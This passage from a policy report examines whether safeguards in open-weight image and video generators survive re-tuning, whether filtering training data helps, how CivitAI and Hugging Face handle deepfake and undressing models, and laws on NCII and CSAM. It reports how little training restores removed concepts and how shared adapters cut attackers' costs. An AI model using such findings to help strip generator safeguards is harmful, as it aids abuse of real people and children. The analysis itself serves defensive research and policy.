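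The basic mechanism should carry over from image models to video models, because people re-tune both by minimizing the same kind of training error. A different architecture probably doesn't help much. Many video generators are transformers, as are the image models FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. In *SPQR*, Gandikota and colleagues' method scored 0.68 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.60 on the larger Stable Diffusion XL and 0.56 on Stable Diffusion 3. UCE scored 0.94, 0.86 and 0.85 on the same three models. These figures give no reason to expect bigger, newer models to keep their safeguards better.

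Whether a method survives further training may depend on how it stores its changes. T2VUnlearning adapts Gandikota and colleagues' training goal, which did poorly in several image tests, but stores its changes in separate adapters. Receler, an image method that also uses small adapters, was the most resistant method that Aladawi and colleagues tested, and neither of the concepts it removed returned. T2VUnlearning might therefore survive harmless re-tuning better than Gandikota and colleagues' image method, although users can still remove its adapters.

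Removed actions may take an attacker longer to restore than removed images. A still picture is enough to show a model what a naked body looks like, but a stabbing unfolds over many frames, so the model may need more varied examples to relearn it. But a Telegram user mentioned a sex-act adapter soon after Wan 2.1's release, which suggests that a video model can learn a new movement quickly, although Wan had no known concept removal to reverse.

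Each training step takes more computing resources on video than on images because a clip has many more positions to process. More efficient techniques offset part of this, and *ChronoLock* (2026), which aims to protect people's videos from unauthorised use in re-tuning video generators, calls such re-tuning "both feasible and increasingly lightweight". Defenders also need more resources for video. ResAlign needed up to 56 gigabytes of memory to protect Stable Diffusion 1.4, a small model by current standards, and it simulates many rounds of re-tuning, while an attacker needs only one.

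Harmless re-tuning can also be far more extensive than in these tests. Pika's version of H3 and Apple's generator based on Wan 2.1 probably changed the original models much more than 200 training steps on a small set of pictures would. A safeguard that survives the tests could therefore still be lost in the versions most people use.

### Resistance as a cost

Reporting how much work it takes to break a safeguard is more informative than calling it robust. A developer could report how many harmful examples, training steps and hours of computing an attacker needs to reach a stated nudity rate, and how much the computing would cost. Aladawi and colleagues made a similar measurement by counting how many harmless training images it took for a removed concept to return. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on up to 500 images, starting with subjects similar to the removed one. They counted the concept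 as back once a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of outputs and the outputs also matched the prompt well enough.

In the worst case, a model tuned to remove golf balls could generate them again after about 50 training images. A defence by Aladawi and colleagues raised this to about 200. It also kept Van Gogh's style below the threshold for counting as returned, though only just, with recognition peaking at 28.6%. With a different removal method, the defence didn't delay the return of golf balls. It takes about six minutes to apply, compared with two hours for meta-unlearning. Aladawi and colleagues say it ensures that later training can't undo the removal, but it restricts only the developer's own training steps, and anyone who trains the model later can ignore that restriction.

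The measured cost of removing safety tuning applies only to the attack that the researchers tried. A better attack or cheaper chips would lower it. An attacker who fails with one setting can try another, so researchers should test several and report the cost of the cheapest one that works.

Sharing lowers the cost far more. If one person spends C on training an adapter and N people use it, the average cost per user is:

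C / N + d

where d is the small cost of downloading and loading the file. The celebrity adapters and other variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted on CivitAI had an average of about 430 downloads each. At that rate, each download accounts for 0.23% of the training cost. If immunisation made training ten times as expensive, the share would rise to 2.3% of the old cost, which most users would never notice because they don't pay it. The uploader does, and a tenfold increase might put off a hobbyist. But only a few people have to persist.

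Attackers won't break a safeguard if avoiding it is easier. If the developer released the original model before adding protection, or if a rival offers an equally good model with none, an attacker can start with that unprotected model instead.

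## Does filtering the training data protect better?

Safety fine-tuning and immunisation both start from a model that has already learned to generate harmful content. A developer can instead leave that content out of the training data. The argument for filtering is that someone re-tuning the model would have to teach it to generate harmful content, rather than just restore an ability that is still in the weights.

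The argument holds only if the filter removes nearly all the unwanted material, the model can't assemble the concept from other things it has learned, and teaching a new concept takes much more work than restoring a suppressed one. The evidence so far suggests that filtering makes unmodified models safer but doesn't make image generators much harder to re-tune.

### What happened when Stability AI filtered its data

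Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 1.x on weakly filtered web images. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, it removed images that an automatic score marked as adult content. Kamachee and colleagues counted what people on CivitAI had made with each version and with the later SDXL. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), Wu, Shen and colleagues tested the unmodified models on 1,334 risky prompts, most of them sexual, and measured the share of images that a classifier flagged as unsafe.

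| Measure | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search hits for sexual images | at least 179,345 | 128 | at least 300,000 |
| Sexual model variants | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Other variants (calculated from the ratio) | about 76,000 | about 930 | about 28,000 |
| Ratio of sexual to other variants | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Unsafe images from the unmodified model | 20.9% (version 1.5) | 14.4% (version 2.1) | 11.3% |

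The raw counts exaggerate the effect of filtering. Version 2.x had 199 times fewer sexual variants than 1.x, but it also had about 81 times fewer other variants because few people built on it. The ratio of sexual to other variants, which corrects for this, was 59% lower for 2.x.

Even the ratio doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because Stability AI also changed the text encoder and raised the resolution. One Reddit user quoted by Kamachee and colleagues called version 2.0 poor for celebrities and artists as well as for sexual content. Another wrote that people had abandoned it because it couldn't generate sexual content. If that is true, filtering caused part of the drop in overall use, and the ratio understates the filter's effect.

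The unmodified models' output changed less than their use did. The share of unsafe images fell by 31% between version 1.5 and version 2.1, which still generated nude figures for some art-related prompts.

SDXL had the lowest share of unsafe images but the highest ratio of sexual variants. Stability AI didn't disclose how it had filtered the training data. Wu and colleagues guess from the low share of unsafe images that the company used a filter, in which case filtering didn't stop people from re-tuning SDXL for sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues infer from the many sexual variants that the company had gone back to training on sexual content. That would mean a model trained on such content can still do well in a test of the unmodified version.

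### Why Wan 2.1's filter may have failed

Alibaba also reports filtering the training data for Wan 2.1, yet Wan became the leading open model family for sexual video on CivitAI. Alibaba's technical report, *Wan* (2025), describes this filter in only one sentence and doesn't give the cut-off for the safety scores it used. The first round of filtering removed about half the candidate data, but it also screened for blur, overexposure, on-screen text and short clips. Kamachee and colleagues asked Alibaba for details and received no reply.

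The cut-off may have been too loose. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) applies what it calls a conservative cut-off of 0.2 to one set of web images and still keeps over 90% of them. A looser cut-off can miss many unsafe images. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) took 1.5 million web photographs from a public collection, all scored at 0.5 or below by the collection itself. Of these, 6.1% were flagged by at least one of four other classifiers, although these classifiers also looked for violence and other harms.

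In the concept-removal tests, unmodified Wan models already showed nudity in most frames when researchers prompted them for it, so adapters made after release can't be the whole explanation.

Alibaba might also have removed nearly all explicit material and still ended up with a model that generates nudity, if the model could assemble it from images of skin, swimwear and classical art. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened or the filter was too loose without knowing the filter's cut-off or seeing a sample of the data.

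### Training the same model on different data

Friedrich and colleagues ran a controlled version of the Stable Diffusion comparison by training the same image generator from scratch several times and changing only the training images. A classifier marked 1.2% of their 7.9 million images as unsafe in one of nine categories, including nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm. They removed these images for one version and duplicated them for others. They then tested each model with 9,000 adversarial prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. They also fine-tuned every model on about 3,000 harmless pictures chosen for their beauty.

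| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs | Unsafe outputs after harmless re-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5.0% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Filtering reduced unsafe outputs without measurably reducing image quality. Nudity and sexual content depended most on the training data, while hate and self-harm showed no clear trend. Harmless prompts led to unsafe images only about 1% of the time, whatever the training data.

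The researchers describe the results before re-tuning with a curve, where p is the unsafe share of the training images and q the share of unsafe outputs, both in per cent:

q = 16.6 + 10.6 · p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

At p = 1.2 the fraction equals one half, so the contamination already in the data causes about half of the largest possible increase. If a filter caught 90% of the unsafe images, p would fall to 0.12 and q to about 17.3%, close to the result of perfect filtering. This is only an estimate, because the researchers trained no model with a share between 0% and 0.6%, but it suggests that a good filter doesn't have to be perfect.

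The larger problem is that the figure is still 16.6% when the training data contains no flagged images. Keeping only images that four classifiers all accepted lowered it to 13.6%. Training on filtered web photographs instead of AI-generated pictures raised it to 23.1%. Switching to a text encoder trained to avoid unsafe meanings helped more than stricter filtering, lowering the figure to 9.6%.

Harmless re-tuning also removed much of the benefit of filtering. Before re-tuning, the fully filtered model produced 4.0 percentage points fewer unsafe images than the model trained on the original data. Afterward, the difference was 1.3 points. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that re-tuning made the models more capable and realistic in general, which also made them better at carrying out harmful requests.

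### Building a forbidden concept from permitted ones

Friedrich and colleagues think the remaining unsafe images come largely from the model's ability to combine things that are safe separately. In one sample of their prompts, 154 of the roughly 400 about nudity led the fully filtered model to produce an unsafe image. The classifier used for filtering had missed some unsafe training images, but the other three classifiers, by majority vote, flagged only 1.0% of the training images it let through.

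Such combinations are a particular concern for CSAM. A model that has learned about children and adult sexual content separately might combine them without ever having seen an abuse image, so a developer has to remove at least one of the two from the training data. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested removing images of children, using a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for the forbidden combination. They trained Stable Diffusion models from scratch on two datasets, with and without filtering, and asked people to judge the generated images.

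The best detector found 94% of the pictures of children in one dataset, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. The researchers measured protection by the number of attempts a user needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the number needed for a 95% chance of success is the smallest n for which:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

Simple prompting took 12 attempts against the filtered models on the smaller dataset and 9 on the larger one. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of 22–24% per image, so filtering is a weak barrier to simple prompting. After a short re-tuning, attacks on the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than attacks on the unfiltered ones.

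Creţu and colleagues also tested perfect filtering. They chose a Pokémon character that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could not have seen, because it first appeared after the model's training. No prompt produced the character. After they trained an adapter on 200 pictures of it, 87 of 100 generated images showed the character wearing glasses. The model had learned the new concept and could combine it with one it already knew.

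Similarly, *Opt-In Art* (2024) trained an image generator on almost no paintings or drawings and found that a small adapter could still teach it an artist's style from a few examples.

These results weaken the claim that teaching a concept is much harder than restoring one. Aladawi and colleagues used about 50 images to restore golf balls to a model after the concept had been removed, and Creţu and colleagues used 200 to teach a model a new character. The experiments differ, and 200 was not a minimum, but both numbers are tiny compared with the millions of images in the original training.

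Filtering children from the training data does not protect an open-weight model against someone who re-tunes it, but it does give some protection against people who only write prompts. Creţu and colleagues' conclusion that it offers open-weight models no protection is therefore too strong. All of these controlled tests used image generators. A video generator may also need to learn an unfamiliar movement, which could take more examples.

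### How far the evidence from language models reaches

The best evidence that filtering can withstand re-tuning comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Even after 10,000 steps of re-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, the filtered models still had much less knowledge of the subject than an unfiltered model. They withstood over ten times as much re-tuning as models with safety tuning alone. Re-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge.

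The result may not carry over to nudity, partly because explicit pictures and videos are plentiful, whereas O'Brien and colleagues expect a shortage of good training text to hold attackers back. They note that the dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. Computing power was not much of an obstacle even in their experiment, where each attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards.

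How well filtering works also depends on the kind of knowledge being removed. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Nudity seems to fall in between, because a model has to learn what a naked body looks like but can learn much of that from ordinary pictures of people.

Filtered language models could still answer dangerous questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An image-to-video model gets part of its information from the starting picture, so filtering its training data may protect less. Fine-tuning on harmless data did no damage in *Deep Ignorance*, but it clearly made Friedrich and colleagues' filtered image model less safe.

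Kamachee and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance*, which two of them also worked on, when they argue that filtering substantially raises the barrier to misusing image and video generators. The image experiments support the weaker claim that filtering reduces how much of the unwanted content the released model produces, and that restoring what was lost takes some extra training.

### What filtering costs

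For a developer who is about to train a new model anyway, filtering may add little computing. O'Brien and colleagues picked out suspicious documents with a keyword list and checked them with a small classifier, which together took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. Filtering images can take far more. Creţu and colleagues needed eight data-centre GPUs for nine days to check 34 million images. At that speed, checking the 5 billion images behind Stable Diffusion 2.0 would take about 250,000 GPU-hours, more than the 150,000 that Gandikota and colleagues give for training the model. A simpler classifier would be faster but might miss more.

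Filtering can also remove useful knowledge. When Creţu and colleagues filtered out images of children, one model became worse at drawing playgrounds, and mothers looked older. Standard measures of image quality mostly missed these changes, so filtering may have done similar damage in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment even though they found no measurable loss of quality. A filter for nudity could discard surgical footage, anatomy lessons and classical sculpture along with pornography. Neither study tested medical images, so it is unclear how much medical knowledge a filtered model would lose or whether a developer could prevent this by keeping verified medical material.

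Removing a broader category of training data gives more protection but makes the model less useful. Creţu and colleagues describe an early image generator, GLIDE, whose developers removed pictures of people from one version's training data. The developers then couldn't get that version to draw people, a limit few film-makers would accept in a video generator.

Filtering the training data does nothing for models that are already public. The developer would have to train a replacement from scratch. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, anyone who disliked the filtered model could stay with 1.5, and the number of 1.5 variants on CivitAI suggests that many people did.

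## What can developers and hosting sites do about release?

A developer has the most control over an open-weight model before anyone downloads it. Afterwards, the sites that distribute the model and its adapters can do more than the developer.

### What developers disclose

Kamachee and colleagues searched the technical reports and licences of the ten model families popular in October 2025 for five kinds of measure against NCII and CSAM. They also wrote to the developers of all ten, but only the makers of CogVideoX replied, briefly.

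| Measure | Models whose public documents mention it | Added by email |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from the training data | Wan (one sentence) | CogVideoX |
| Safety fine-tuning, concept removal or immunisation | None | None |
| Testing for sexual content | Cosmos | CogVideoX |
| Staged release | None | None |
| Licence terms against NCII | Stable Video Diffusion, Stable Virtual Camera, HunyuanVideo, AnimateDiff-Lightning, Cosmos | None |

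The most common measure, a ban in the licence, is also the weakest, because a company can't see what people do with a downloaded copy. Stable Video Diffusion's licence has two sections against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), yet the model had the largest share of sexual hits in the Reddit count. For LTX-Video, SeedVR2 and Mochi 1, the researchers found none of the five measures.

An earlier version of the audit credited Nvidia with post-training safeguards for Cosmos. The revised version credits it only with red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce forbidden content. Kamachee and colleagues note that some AI developers test how an open-weight model behaves after harmful re-tuning, so methods for such tests exist, although none of the ten reports includes one.

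A developer that reports no safeguards may still have some. CogVideoX's developers said by email, without giving details, that they had filtered the training data and tested for sexual content, and other companies may have taken similar steps without publishing them. The researchers may also have missed reports in Chinese, since they read only English documents and several of the developers are Chinese. Companies have a reason not to describe their safeguards, because doing so gives critics something to examine. But withholding this information makes it hard to learn which measures work.

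The audit predates H3 and LTX-2.5, so it can't show whether the developers of newer models disclose more. MiniMax's answers about H3's licence describe protections that run on the company's own servers and don't apply to a downloaded copy. To judge a new release, outsiders would need to know how strict the data filter was and how much sexual content the finished model produces before and after re-tuning.

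### Ways of releasing a model

Developers have options between keeping a model entirely on their own servers and publishing all of it.

| Release | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed service | Clips made from their requests | Filter requests, suspend users, change the model |
| Re-tuning through a service | A customised model that stays on the developer's servers | Screen the training material, test the result, withdraw it |
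| Partial weights | Some components to run and change | Keep a capability back until someone rebuilds it |
| Staged release | A hosted version first and the weights later | Study misuse and change the model before publishing it |
| Full weights | The whole model, permanently | Publish a newer version |

A company that runs a closed service has the means to prevent misuse but may not use them. Grok's connection to X, for example, let people make, publish and reshare sexual deepfakes in one place. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, experts had expected such images to come mainly from open models and to spread through underground or encrypted chats.

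Re-tuning through a service could meet many ordinary needs, such as a consistent character or a house style. The developer can reject training material that contains sexual images or an unfamiliar person's face, and can repeat its safety tests on the finished model. Repeating the tests is necessary because even harmless training can weaken a safeguard, as the image experiments showed. But customers have to hand over their material, which may rule out the service for a film studio with unreleased footage or a hospital with patient videos.

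Withholding part of the weights has caused little delay so far. H3 was released without its 2K module, and Nvidia soon made a replacement. That module also affects picture quality more than safety. Withholding the ability to generate video from a photograph would do more against NCII, since most victims aren't famous enough for the model to reproduce their faces without one. But researchers have already built add-on modules that let Wan copy a person's appearance from a portrait, so this too would probably only delay misuse.

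Staged release gives a developer time to find and fix problems before publishing a model's weights. Kamachee and colleagues suggest beta tests and re-tuning services as early stages, in which a company can watch how people use the model and then, for example, remove a concept. This helps only if the company looks for the right problems. Stability AI held a beta test before it released Stable Diffusion 1.0, but the test reportedly didn't check for NCII. Sand.ai launched MAGI-2 as a service first, but delaying the weights protects people only if the company uses the time for testing.

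Even a careful trial shows only some of the ways a model can be misused. Offenders who avoid hosted services won't take part, so the developer will mostly see casual misuse. A trial that accepts only prompts also doesn't test re-tuning. And running a video model for the public costs money, so staged release is harder for universities and small companies than for Alibaba or Nvidia. A small developer could instead give a few outside testers the weights early and ask them to re-tune the model.

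### CivitAI's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

Most people get models and adapters from a few large sites, so these sites can make misuse easier or harder. CivitAI reported that people trained 446,000 LoRA adapters on its site in 2024.

In May 2025 it banned models that imitate real people. Kamachee and colleagues attribute the change to new regulations and pressure from payment companies. In *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, the Oxford Internet Institute welcomed the decision and expected it to remove all of the roughly 35,000 deepfake models in the institute's study.

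Users responded by saving copies of the banned models and re-uploading over 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. These were image models, and their number is about a seventh of the celebrity variants that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on CivitAI. The ban therefore seems to have made most of these models harder to find without destroying them. The number re-uploaded may understate what survived, because users presumably saved the most popular models first, and others may have kept private copies.

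Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent. Yet some of the re-uploaded models stayed up for nearly five months despite several removal requests, according to Kamachee and colleagues. Reporters for the AI news publication Transformer sent the company links to models they had found in July 2025 (*Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*). Hugging Face removed some of them but left others, including a video model that referred to an actress at the age of 15. Its executives had written elsewhere that "responsibility lies with society as a whole" for deepfake pornography. In June 2026, Transformer reporters found tools on the site for making fake nudes of named American politicians (*Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*).

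CivitAI's ban also has a gap that matters more for video than for images. It covers models designed to imitate a particular person, but a user can give an image-to-video model a photograph of someone and add a sexual adapter that isn't designed to imitate anyone. In May 2026, a year after the ban, Kamachee and colleagues searched model names on CivitAI and Hugging Face for terms often associated with NCII and CSAM and found over 29,000 models, most of them apparently on CivitAI. This count is only a rough indication of how many such models remain, because some of the terms are everyday words and a name doesn't prove what a model is for.

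### The July 2026 investigation of Hugging Face

Hugging Face also lets people run models in the browser through apps called Spaces. Visitors never receive the weights, so a filter can work there as it does on a hosted service.

For *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected the most popular Spaces in 14 categories and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Of the nearly 500 Spaces audited, only about 15 (3%) checked their output, and none checked the prompts or pictures that visitors supplied. WIRED reported the findings on 28 July.

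This code audit is the only part of the study that included video. In the second part, the researchers asked nine leading image-editing models to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied with a plain request. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

For the third part, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. An AI model classified about 790 of them (73%) as sexual. Of these, 83% were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the picture, and about 53 (6.7%) targeted a minor.

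Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because they didn't advertise the Spaces for sexual content. But it could be too high for image-editing Spaces in general. An unknown Space may attract people who couldn't get sexual images from better-known tools, and someone who got an error message may have reworded the request and tried again. The researchers recorded nothing that identified users, so they can't say how many people sent the requests. They also don't know how many of the pictures showed real people. Even a much lower share would still mean that many visitors tried to get such images without downloading anything.

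Only 3.6% of requests involved recognisable people, so a ban on celebrity models would affect few requests. A filter on the app itself could protect anyone in an uploaded photograph. It would also be useful for image-to-video apps, which often start from the same kind of picture.

In a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Wood Hassan asked Hugging Face what it had done about the findings. The letter cites reports that the company had admitted a "gap" in some developers' safeguards, but considered it technically impossible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole site. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Childhood also referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities.

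Hugging Face's objection is plausible for a universal filter, since outside developers write the Spaces and each can handle requests differently. But the company can find the apps that will undress people without inspecting every request. A week after the study, the researchers reported on the project's page, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), that they had built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce NCII, and had used it to find such Spaces on the site. They gave no error rates, so it isn't clear how many harmless apps the prototype would flag. Hugging Face could start by testing the most popular image and video apps, and have a person check each result before taking an app down.

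A site-wide rule would also work better than leaving the decision to each app's author, because if one author adds a filter, visitors can switch to one of the many unfiltered apps. Site-wide rules would work better for uploads too. One account had uploaded 975 of CivitAI's celebrity variants, so suspending the most active uploaders could remove many models at once. Comparing new files with banned ones would catch exact copies.

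Hugging Face also has to decide what to do about models that someone has stripped of safeguards. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. The article is about cyberattacks, but the same decision arises when someone re-tunes a video generator and uploads the result. The article also reports Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which links the developer of Cosmos with the main site for sharing its competitors' models.

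### Is it too late for safeguards?

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that safeguards are pointless once one capable, unprotected model is public. On this argument, a person who can't make abusive clips with a new model can use Wan 2.2 instead. In their view, safeguards and moderation still stop unskilled people, prevent models from producing sexual content by accident, and keep abusive tools from becoming normal. They stress that many of the people who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill, though they don't give a figure.

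Kamachee and colleagues' main comparison is with online piracy. Pirated films remain available to anyone determined enough, but removing links to pirated content from search results raised legal sales by 11–14% in research they cite. Other research found that people turned to legal sources when search engines ranked piracy sites lower.

The comparison works best for hosting sites, because CivitAI and Hugging Face help people find models much as a search engine helps them find films. A teenager who sees no undressing app in the results may well give up. Bouchaud and Semenzin's experiment supports this, since the people who sent those requests relied on a free browser tool, and probably only some of them could have run a model at home.

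It works less well for people who already have a model. Someone who wants to watch another pirated film has to find it, while a downloaded generator can produce any number of clips without another search. Film viewers can also get the same film legally, but people making NCII have no legal way to buy what they want, so fewer of them may switch to something harmless. The 11–14% is a rise in legal sales rather than a fall in piracy, so it can't be used to estimate how many abusive videos a safeguard would prevent.

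The number of offenders also matters less here than in piracy. If half of the people who pirate films stopped, film companies' losses might fall by roughly half. But the number of NCII videos might hardly change if the half of offenders who stopped had made few of them. There could still be far fewer victims, because a teenager who gives up might otherwise have targeted a classmate whom no other offender knows.

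Kamachee and colleagues also argue that early choices shape what others build later. Their example is LAION-5B, the image collection used to train Stable Diffusion. Its creators released it in March 2022, researchers found CSAM in it in December 2023, and a cleaned version followed in August 2024. By then, developers had trained several widely used models on the original. This is a good argument for acting before release, but it also supports the opposing view, because the cleaned collection couldn't change the models that already existed.

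### What a release adds

The dispute depends largely on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what was already possible:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose people would make 1,000 abusive clips a month with the models already public. Releasing a new model would raise the total to 1,300 without safeguards, or to 1,100 with them. The new model's marginal risk is therefore 300 clips a month without safeguards and 100 with them. The safeguards prevent 200 clips a month, although they don't affect the 1,000 made with existing models.

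If an equally good unprotected model is already available, both versions add very little, and the critics are largely right about that release. Stable Diffusion 2.0 may have been such a case. But an older model is a poor substitute if the new one is more realistic, adds convincing speech or runs on a cheaper graphics card. H3 has overtaken Wan, for example, and the developers of each new leading model get another chance to limit what they add.

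The same reasoning can mislead when several companies use it. Suppose three companies release equally capable, unprotected models in the same month, and any one of the models alone would have raised the total from 1,000 clips to 1,300. Each company can correctly say that its own release made almost no difference, given the other two, yet together the releases added 300 clips. Kamachee and colleagues warn that the cat-out-of-the-bag argument gives companies an excuse for a race to the bottom, which could happen in this way. A common standard for hosting sites or developers would avoid the problem because it would apply to all three companies.

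Nobody appears to have measured the marginal risk of an open video model. The counts of sexual content show which models people chose, but not how much they would have made without those models. If Wan had never existed, some of its users would have chosen HunyuanVideo and others might have made nothing. The IWF's video figures don't show this either, because they don't identify the generators. A better estimate would need the number of abusive clips before and after a release, the generator behind each clip, and some idea of what the person who made it would otherwise have used.

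### What openness is good for

Publishing weights also has benefits, which marginal risk doesn't count. Kamachee and colleagues say that open models spread power among more organisations and make independent safety research possible. They don't conclude that open models do more harm than good, and they argue that developers can substantially reduce NCII without giving up open releases.

The clearest benefit of open release in video is competition. Pika adapted H3 for film-makers and Apple built a generator on Wan 2.1, and neither had to train a large model from scratch. Smaller companies can do the same without depending on a supplier that might raise its prices or close the service. Running a model locally also keeps prompts and pictures private, which matters to a journalist or a patient. Offenders value this privacy too, and a developer can't offer it only to legitimate users.

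Most of these benefits don't depend on a model's ability to produce nudity. A film-maker can use a version of H3 that can't generate explicit scenes, as long as the safeguard doesn't spoil footage of swimmers, dancers or medical subjects. Adults who make sexual videos with everyone's consent would lose some use of the model, because it needs nearly the same abilities to make consensual videos as abusive ones. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge this loss and note that some countries may protect consensual material as free expression. A developer who filters the training data or removes nudity can't avoid it, but a hosting site can forbid abusive tools and still allow other adult content.

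Research on safeguards depends on open weights most directly. Xie and colleagues needed the weights to search for removed concepts in CogVideoX and Wan 2.2, and Kundu and colleagues needed them for their work on steering. Outsiders can't run either test on Wan 3.0, because Alibaba has kept its weights private.

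## What does the law ask of those who release or host these models?

Developers and hosting sites have mostly decided for themselves how much to do about misuse, but laws passed in 2025 and 2026 leave them less choice. Older rules applied mainly to people who made or shared images. Some of the new laws also apply to platforms that carry the images, suppliers of tools made for abuse, sites that host models, and developers of general-purpose video generators.

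### People who make or share images

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI fakes. Recording Law's *Arkansas Deepfake Laws* gives the maximum sentence as two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Someone who makes a fake video of an adult and keeps it private doesn't break this law, because the crime requires publication.

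Arkansas and Britain also punish people who make such images. The Arkansas General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Deepfake Visual Material of a Sexual Nature* (Act 827, 2025) applies to anyone who knowingly creates or distributes a realistic sexual fake of an identifiable person without consent. A first offence is a misdemeanour and later ones are felonies. Britain's new offences, which include creating a fake intimate image of an adult, took effect on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act enter into force*.

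These laws apply whatever software the offender used, whether or not it had safeguards. But police are much less likely to find someone who runs a model offline than someone whose requests a company has logged.

### Platforms that carry the images

The TAKE IT DOWN Act also requires platforms to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with known identical copies. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that this duty covers websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for user-generated content. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced it since 19 May 2026 and can seek $53,088 per violation.

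The FTC began enforcing the Take It Down Act by sending letters. Shortly before the deadline, it reminded large companies of their duties, including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). A day after the deadline, it warned 12 "nudify" websites, which use AI to undress people in photographs. The Southern Maryland Chronicle's *FTC sends warning letters to 12 nudify AI websites* (2026) describes the apparent violation as failing to offer victims a clear way to request removal. A nudify site could presumably fix that by adding a request form, without ceasing to produce the images.

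The duty to remove identical copies also does little against someone with a video generator, who can make a new clip of the same victim in minutes. According to the National Law Review, the FTC has suggested hashing, which recognises copies of a removed file by their digital fingerprint. A newly generated clip has a new fingerprint, so the victim has to find and report it separately. Because the duty concerns images, it doesn't require CivitAI or Hugging Face to remove a model or adapter that produces them.

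### Suppliers of tools made for abuse

Britain has gone further with section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), in force since 29 June, under which it is a crime to make, adapt or supply a "thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so a LoRA adapter qualifies. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the supplier provided it for that use, so an uploader cannot escape liability just by giving an undressing adapter an innocent name.

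A separate British offence covers generators made or adapted to create CSAM and carries a maximum sentence of five years. In late August 2026, the official text of the act still marked this offence as not in force. It includes possession as well as supply, so it would apply to someone who downloads such an adapter but never makes an image with it. Section 99 has no equivalent for adult images.

The government says it created the CSAM offence because offenders train ordinary models on abuse imagery, or on the likeness of a particular child, and sell the results. British law already banned the images but not the models. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets people who optimise models for abuse.

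### Sites that host models

Both British offences exempt a site that stores a user's file without knowing what it is, provided the site removes it promptly on finding out. Victims and researchers can therefore act against a model, as well as an image, by reporting it to the site. If these rules had applied in 2025, Hugging Face would have taken a legal risk by leaving reported tools online for months. But the provisions don't require sites to look for abusive models, so a site that never checks stays protected until someone tells it about one.

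The Utah Legislature passed *HB0276* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and prohibits services that generate images for their users from distributing fake intimate images without obtaining and verifying consent. An earlier draft, *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026), limited the prohibition to services that process requests on computers they control. If the final version keeps that limit, it will cover a website that runs Wan for its visitors but not a person who runs Wan at home.

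### Developers of general models in the EU

The EU's AI Act treats some video generators as general-purpose models and requires their developers to document them. According to EUbusiness, the European Commission's guidelines include text-to-video models trained with more than 10²³ computing operations in this category. The guidelines also exempt open-source models from some duties if they meet transparency conditions, EUbusiness reports. A model whose licence restricts commercial use may not qualify for the exemption, which doesn't cover the act's prohibitions or labelling rules.

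The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU AI Act to ban systems that generate CSAM, or realistic intimate images or videos of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

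A developer breaks the rule by offering a system intended for such material. It can also break the rule with a general system if both of these conditions hold:

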